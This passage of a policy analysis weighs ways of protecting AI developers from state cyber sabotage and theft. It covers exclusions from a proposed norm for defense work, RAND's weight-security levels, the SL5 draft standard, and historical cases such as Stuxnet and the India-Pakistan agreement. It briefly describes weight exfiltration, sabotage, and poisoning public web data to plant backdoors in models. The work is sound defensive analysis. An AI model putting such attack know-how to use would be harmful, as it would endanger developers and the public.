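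Moving the model to government servers also makes it harder for the developer to see how the military uses it. A developer that wants to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons has a reason to keep the model on its own servers, where it can monitor requests and cut off access, but an enemy might then attack those servers. Outside auditors with security clearance could check how the military uses a separate copy, although the Anthropic dispute suggests that the Pentagon would resist outside limits on its operations.

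Developers can also label military work digitally so that their software can distinguish it from civilian work. The labels help a company route requests to the right servers and later prove what each server was doing. They offer no direct protection, because an enemy outside the network cannot see them, and publishing them would reveal which systems are military.

Public statements of civilian status can help an attacker that intends to obey the law. A developer can announce which of its sites serve hospitals without waiting for the host government to do so. An enemy may dismiss the statement as propaganda. It must still check a site's status even if the company says nothing.

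Contract terms can limit what a developer does for a military. A company could agree to supply a model but refuse to let its staff join live operations, or require the military to use separate servers during a war. Such terms do not bind the enemy, and the military customer may not accept them. Hickey and colleagues note that some US government contracts require suppliers to continue essential work during a crisis, so a developer may be unable to withdraw when its staff are threatened.

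Another proposal is for developers to ask the government to cover losses caused by its own use of their product, though it will usually agree only in narrow circumstances. Compensation would help a developer rebuild a data center but would do little for hospitals that lost service in the meantime.

The ICRC is developing a digital emblem that could eventually identify computer systems as protected, as a red cross does for an ambulance. The emblem is a cryptographically secured marker that software can recognize. An internet standards group began work on it in July 2025, and the project announced a prototype in July 2026. The emblem is meant for medical and humanitarian systems, so a commercial developer could not put it on a whole data center. A hospital might be able to mark its own system on the developer's servers, which would at least alert military hackers before they shut those servers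 down.

### Whether a peacetime norm should exclude defense work

Governments negotiating a norm against sabotaging AI developers would have to decide whether it covers companies that work for armed forces. Russia and China already complain about the military role of American technology companies, so they may refuse to protect those companies. They could cite norm 13(k) as a precedent, since it protects emergency response teams on the understanding that states will not use those teams for attacks abroad.

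Supporters of an exclusion can also argue that a company should not claim the protection due to a neutral business while helping an army prepare for war. Without an exclusion, an army might move its most important work onto commercial servers to protect it from rivals.

The exclusion could apply to a whole company, to any facility that does military work, or only to military systems.

| What loses protection | What stays protected | Main weakness |
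|---|---|---|
| Every developer with a defense contract | Developers without one | Leaves out most of the American frontier |
| Every facility that does military work | Civilian-only facilities | Outsiders often cannot tell which these are |
| Systems that only armed forces use, and systems used for offensive cyber operations | Public services, general training runs and updates for civilian users | Armies could hide work on shared servers |

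Excluding whole companies with military contracts would defeat the norm's purpose. In July 2025, it would have removed protection from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and all their civilian customers. A hospital using Gemini would have lost protection because soldiers also used Gemini to write memos. Protection would also depend on contract disputes. Anthropic might have regained it when the Pentagon canceled the company's contracts, even though American forces were still using Claude in a war.

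An exclusion based on facilities would spare more civilians but would be hard to apply, because developers can easily move work between buildings and military customers often demand secrecy. A rival that wanted to sabotage a training cluster could claim to have secret evidence of a military user, and the developer could not disprove the claim without opening its records.

The narrowest exclusion fits the purpose of the norm best. A possible text is:

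> A state should not treat an AI developer's military customers as a reason to damage or disrupt the developer's systems through cyber operations. This protection does not cover systems that only armed forces use, or systems the developer uses to conduct offensive cyber operations for a government.

Under this text, a separate military copy of a model would lose protection, but the public copies would keep it. A general training run would also stay protected, even if an army hoped to buy the finished model. The second exception follows the bargain in 13(k). It would affect companies that join the American program of private cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, but would cover only the systems they use for those operations.

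Armies could still shield military work in peacetime by running it on servers shared with civilians, and rivals would see that as a serious loophole. Governments could narrow it by promising to keep military systems separate where feasible. In wartime the loophole would give an army little protection, since an enemy could attack the shared servers whenever the law of armed conflict allowed it.

Sabotaging a developer that lost the norm's protection would still be unlawful, because the UN Charter and other peacetime law would still apply. The only difference would be that the victim could not cite the new norm in its complaint.

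## Whether states would comply, and whether better security is the surer protection

A right to complain under a new norm is of little use if other governments ignore the norm, and skeptics expect them to. They argue that a state will damage a rival's AI program if it thinks it must, and hold back if it doesn't, whether or not it has made a promise. On this view, governments should spend their money and effort on making developers harder to attack.

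### The case for relying on defense

Good defenses work against both criminals and intelligence services. A developer does not have to prove who attacked it or wait for a rival government to agree to anything. Defenses that stop an attack keep the model safe, whereas a developer that relied on a state's promise not to attack can only protest after the state breaks it.

Current defenses also leave plenty of room for improvement. Arnold cites Gladstone AI's finding that some attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyze a data center. IAPS concludes that AI data centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. Security is therefore harder to postpone than diplomacy, because a developer cannot easily rebuild a finished campus, while diplomats can return to an unfinished text in five years.

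Companies are unlikely to solve the problem alone. IAPS expects them to spend too little on security because other people bear part of the harm from a breach. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a safety-focused company should not adopt the highest level of security by itself, because less careful rivals would overtake it. Relying on defense therefore also requires rules, but a government can impose them on its own companies without Russia's or China's agreement.

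The main weakness in this case is that strong defenses also fail. IAPS notes that foreign hackers frequently break into even high-security government systems.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the usual standard for judging a developer's defenses. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. The experts helped score how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. The report then defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers each should stop.

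| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Restricted software for handling weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
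| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The most capable states can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires SL5 to stop. A developer at SL4 might therefore be protected against ordinary spying but still have its model stolen if a foreign leader made the theft a national priority.

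If the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabit per second, copying the two-terabyte model described earlier would take about six months instead of a few hours, giving the developer far more time to notice the theft. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits very effective and easy to work with, while others thought they would fail and interfere with legitimate work.

Slowing outgoing data does not stop sabotage, because a command to delete the model can be a few dozen characters long. RAND's security levels cover only the theft or copying of weights, not attacks on a model's integrity or availability. Many of the measures against theft, such as reducing the number of people with access, also help prevent sabotage, but some can make it easier. For example, RAND advises developers to keep weights on a limited number of systems, which makes theft harder but can make it easier to destroy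 every copy.

Suppose that in any year a thief has a 5 percent chance of copying the weights from a given site, and a saboteur has a 10 percent chance of wiping them there. If the sites fail independently, the numbers are:

| Sites holding a copy | Chance of at least one theft | Chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.01% |

In practice, an attacker with one stolen administrator's account might get into all four sites, which would make losing every copy much more likely. An encrypted backup on a disconnected drive avoids most of the conflict, at least for a finished model.

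RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A later RAND report extends the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques that drive AI progress. These insights are much harder to contain because they are spread across documents, code, conversations and people's memories.

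### A draft standard for the highest level

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit, published a first draft of requirements for the highest security level, SL5, titled *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. It is meant to give developers the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to let them switch to it within six months of deciding to. It also covers sabotage, since it aims to protect models' integrity and availability as well as their secrecy.

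Under the draft, a developer would train and study its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would be kept in "weight enclaves" inside that network. Each enclave would occupy a single facility, run only approved and signed code, and physically limit outgoing data. Traffic between facilities would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that one flawed or compromised device would not expose the traffic. Nobody could work alone in the most sensitive areas.

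These measures would slow research. Staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Developers would also have to persuade chipmakers to add security features that take years to design. MAIM's supporters also object because the standoff they favor depends on data centers remaining vulnerable to a superpower.

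Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can vet their employees well enough without government help. They would quarantine data from outside until software and human reviewers had checked it, but they acknowledge that the best available checks are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

Isolation also cannot protect a public service, which has to answer outside requests. RAND found it infeasible to defend internet-connected models against the most capable states. The copies that hospitals and banks use would therefore remain easier to attack than the ones in the enclaves. Norm 13(f) protects these public copies better than it protects the isolated ones.

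### How far developers are from it

Published estimates put most developers about two levels below the top security level. *Security*, a May 2025 conference talk (Thiergart 2025), estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few had started on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. It also reports that unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access given to a contractor. The case shows how a supplier can weaken a developer's defenses, although using a model is not the same as copying its weights.

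Companies' own plans have also stopped short of the top level. According to *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, a newsletter post, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard did not aim to stop state programs that specifically targeted the company, and Google DeepMind described its planned security levels as recommendations. These are all informal assessments by outsiders or advocates of stronger security. Developers keep the details of their defenses secret, so the gap could be smaller or larger than they suggest.

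*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national program to close the security gap. But specialists in defending AI systems do not expect technology to be enough. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank the field's most important tasks. The experts ranked a national deterrence strategy first, ahead of every technical measure. Under this strategy, the United States would commit to responses such as sanctions if a foreign state stole or sabotaged important AI assets.

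Only 14 people took part in the workshop that produced the scores, so the exact order means little. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, though that gives them no obvious reason to favor deterrence over testing. The ranking supports the idea that defense needs help from governments, but not that the help should be an international norm, since the United States could threaten sanctions without one.

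### What governments did after 2015

The record of norm 13(f) gives skeptics their best evidence. Russia had an expert in the UN group that wrote the norm, and the General Assembly welcomed the group's report on 23 December 2015. That day, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. A year later, another attack shut down a substation and left part of Kyiv without power for about an hour.

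Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence for both attacks, and Russia denied responsibility. Ukraine was already fighting Russian-backed forces in its east, so Russia might have claimed that the grid was a lawful military target, but it never did.

China's conduct is harder to judge against the norm. In May 2023 Microsoft exposed a Chinese state-backed hacking group that it called Volt Typhoon. In February 2024 agencies from five countries warned that the group had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water systems, and had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The hackers were difficult to spot because they relied mainly on tools already present in those networks. China denied involvement.

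*Why the World Needs a New Cyber Treaty for Critical Infrastructure* (Pawlak and Géry, 2024) quotes the agencies' view that the hackers were preparing to attack "in the event of a major crisis or conflict with the United States". Dormant access does not clearly breach norm 13(f). But if a government spends years preparing to shut down another country's water supply, the norm has evidently not led it to rule out doing so in a crisis.

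Pawlak and Géry conclude that the 2015 norms have had a "negligible impact". They cite the International Energy Agency's finding that cyberattacks on infrastructure at least doubled in most sectors between 2020 and 2022. A rise in attacks cannot show whether the norm works, because many attackers are criminals, whom the norm does not address, and because nobody knows how many operations governments considered and rejected. China may have left American systems running because of the norm, because it fears retaliation or because no crisis has come. But if the attributions are right, the norm did not stop Russia from cutting off power or China from preparing to do something similar.

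### India and Pakistan's nuclear sites

A narrower promise has a much better record. Under the *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), neither country may take part, "directly or indirectly", in any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. The wording is broad enough to include cyber operations, though it does not mention them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Pakistan feared that India would do the same to the Pakistani enrichment plant at Kahuta, and the agreement grew out of that fear.

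India and Pakistan exchange lists by 1 January each year giving the latitude and longitude of the reactors, fuel plants and other nuclear sites they have agreed not to attack, according to *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, a reference page by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). They first did so in 1992, according to *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026) from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. News On AIR reported in *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) that the January 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row.

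The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) calls the agreement the only bilateral instrument the two countries have "unfailingly implemented", even during crises. But it notes that the lists cover "at least a set" of their nuclear facilities, so either side may be leaving some out.

India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999 and exchanged drone and air strikes in May 2025, but neither is known to have attacked a nuclear site in those conflicts. In 2025, social media users claimed that India had hit Pakistani nuclear facilities, and a senior Indian air force officer denied that India had struck Kirana Hills, where some of these facilities were said to be. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said no Pakistani facility had released radiation, according to The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025).

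*Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, a University of Maryland study, finds that both countries have consistently complied with the agreement in peace and conflict. NTI's *Risky Business* credits the agreement with limiting the 2025 fighting. The record cannot prove that. Both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and fallout from a bombed reactor could drift back across the border, so they might have spared nuclear sites anyway. The agreement also did not remove their suspicions. In May 1998, Pakistan said it feared an imminent attack on its nuclear installations.

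The agreement still shows that two hostile governments can keep a promise about named sites for decades. Unlike 13(f), it prohibits attacks whether or not they breach another rule of international law, and it covers one small class of targets. India has repeatedly proposed adding civilian and economic targets, according to NTI, and Pakistan has always refused. The United States and China could copy the method by exchanging a short list of training sites and public AI services.

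However, they would have less reason to comply, because wrecking a training cluster releases no fallout and the attacker's own AI companies might benefit. Violations would also be harder to detect, because everyone notices a bombed reactor, while a developer may blame a sabotaged training run on faulty chips.

### Nuclear sites without a pact

Israel and the United States had no comparable agreement with Iran. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing operators normal readings, and may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted responsibility. Stuxnet came before the 2015 norms, so it did not breach them.

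States have also bombed nuclear sites, although the UN Charter's limits on force applied each time. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The Security Council condemned the 1981 attack, but that did not deter the later ones.

The contrast with South Asia seems to favor a specific agreement, but the countries differed in other ways. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and their attackers said they were preventing a hostile government from getting them. The attackers would probably not have signed a promise to leave those sites alone, so the lack of a pact may be more a result of their intent to attack than a cause of the attacks.

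The AI rivalry between the United States and China partly resembles both situations. As in South Asia, each side has valuable sites that the other could attack. But if one side came close to building an AI that its rival feared, the rival's reasons to attack would be more like Israel's in 1981, and a bilateral promise not to attack would then be most likely to fail.

Stuxnet is also evidence against relying on defense alone. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, and the attackers probably introduced the worm on portable drives. RAND lists the Iranian nuclear program among organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. The SL5 draft has far stricter controls on equipment and staff than network isolation alone provides, but nobody has yet tested a complete SL5 facility against a real state attacker.

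### What a broken norm can still do

Supporters of a norm can reply that it is useful even when a state violates it, because it gives other governments a shared reason to respond. In July 2022, hackers disrupted Albania's online government services and destroyed data. Albania blamed Iran and cut diplomatic relations with it. The United States sent experts to help Albania recover, imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry, and said Iran had disregarded the UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure. Iran denied responsibility.

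The norm helped the United States explain why an attack on a small ally concerned other countries, but it did not end the attacks. Within days of the break in relations, hackers disrupted Albania's border control systems, and Albania again blamed Iran. The response to the attacks on Ukraine's grid was much slower. In July 2020, more than four years after the first blackout, the European Union sanctioned the Russian military intelligence unit it held responsible.

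Governments can impose sanctions and send help without citing a norm, so these cases don't show how much the norm added. The norm probably helps mainly by persuading hesitant allies, who can condemn the breach of a shared promise even if they haven't settled disputed points of law. They would still want evidence, and Gekker and colleagues say that the US government generally identifies who carried out a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove this in public.

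Pawlak and Géry would turn the voluntary norms into a treaty that mainly requires states to protect infrastructure and help other states do so. They expect governments to resist binding prohibitions, and they think the states most often linked to hostile operations would reject a court or arbitrator. Governments would more readily accept duties to cooperate, which could also direct aid to where it is missing. For example, several donors have paid for emergency response teams in the same countries, while plans for handling national cyber crises lag behind. A similar treaty for AI would provide much of the defensive work skeptics want, including in countries that host data centers but have few security specialists.

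### What each protects against

Security lowers the chance that an attack will succeed, while a norm can at most reduce the number of attacks. If a rival would otherwise make ten attempts to sabotage a developer over several years, and a norm discouraged two of them, the developer would still face eight.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in ten attempts | At least one success in eight attempts |
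|---|---|---|
| 30% (weak security) | 97% | 94% |
| 10% (better security) | 65% | 57% |

On these invented numbers, better security helps far more than the norm. But the norm becomes more useful as security improves, because two fewer attempts hardly matter to a developer that almost anyone can break into. The calculation assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, and it ignores the possibility that a determined state would try harder.

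The two approaches also cover different threats. The table assumes a norm that bans cyber sabotage and the planting of backdoors but permits spying.

| Threat | Security at the developer | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Potentially strong | None |
| Sabotage of a training run | Potentially strong, and backups limit the loss | Some restraint, mainly in ordinary times |
| Disruption of a public service | Partial, because the service must stay online | Some restraint, and a good case for allied help |
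| Equipment tampered with before delivery | Partial | None, unless the rule also covers supply chains |
| Poisoned public data | Weak | Forbids backdoors, but they are hard to detect |
| Missile strike | Very little | None |

Guards and reinforced entrances can stop an armed break-in, which is on RAND's list of ways to steal weights, but they cannot stop a cruise missile. A rule about cyber operations would not forbid a missile strike either, so a developer would have to depend on the UN Charter, the law of armed conflict and its government's air defenses. The developer can at least keep copies of its weights elsewhere, a worthwhile precaution given the data losses at Amazon's sites in the Emirates.

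Some attacks begin long before anything reaches the developer's network. IAPS warns that a state could tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems before a data center installs them, and it recommends moving the supply of key components away from China. Changing suppliers cannot protect training data taken from the public web, where a state could plant text that creates a backdoor in a model. Developers have to screen for poisoned text, and screening does not yet work well. The norm also depends on screening, because no government can accuse another of planting a backdoor that nobody has found.
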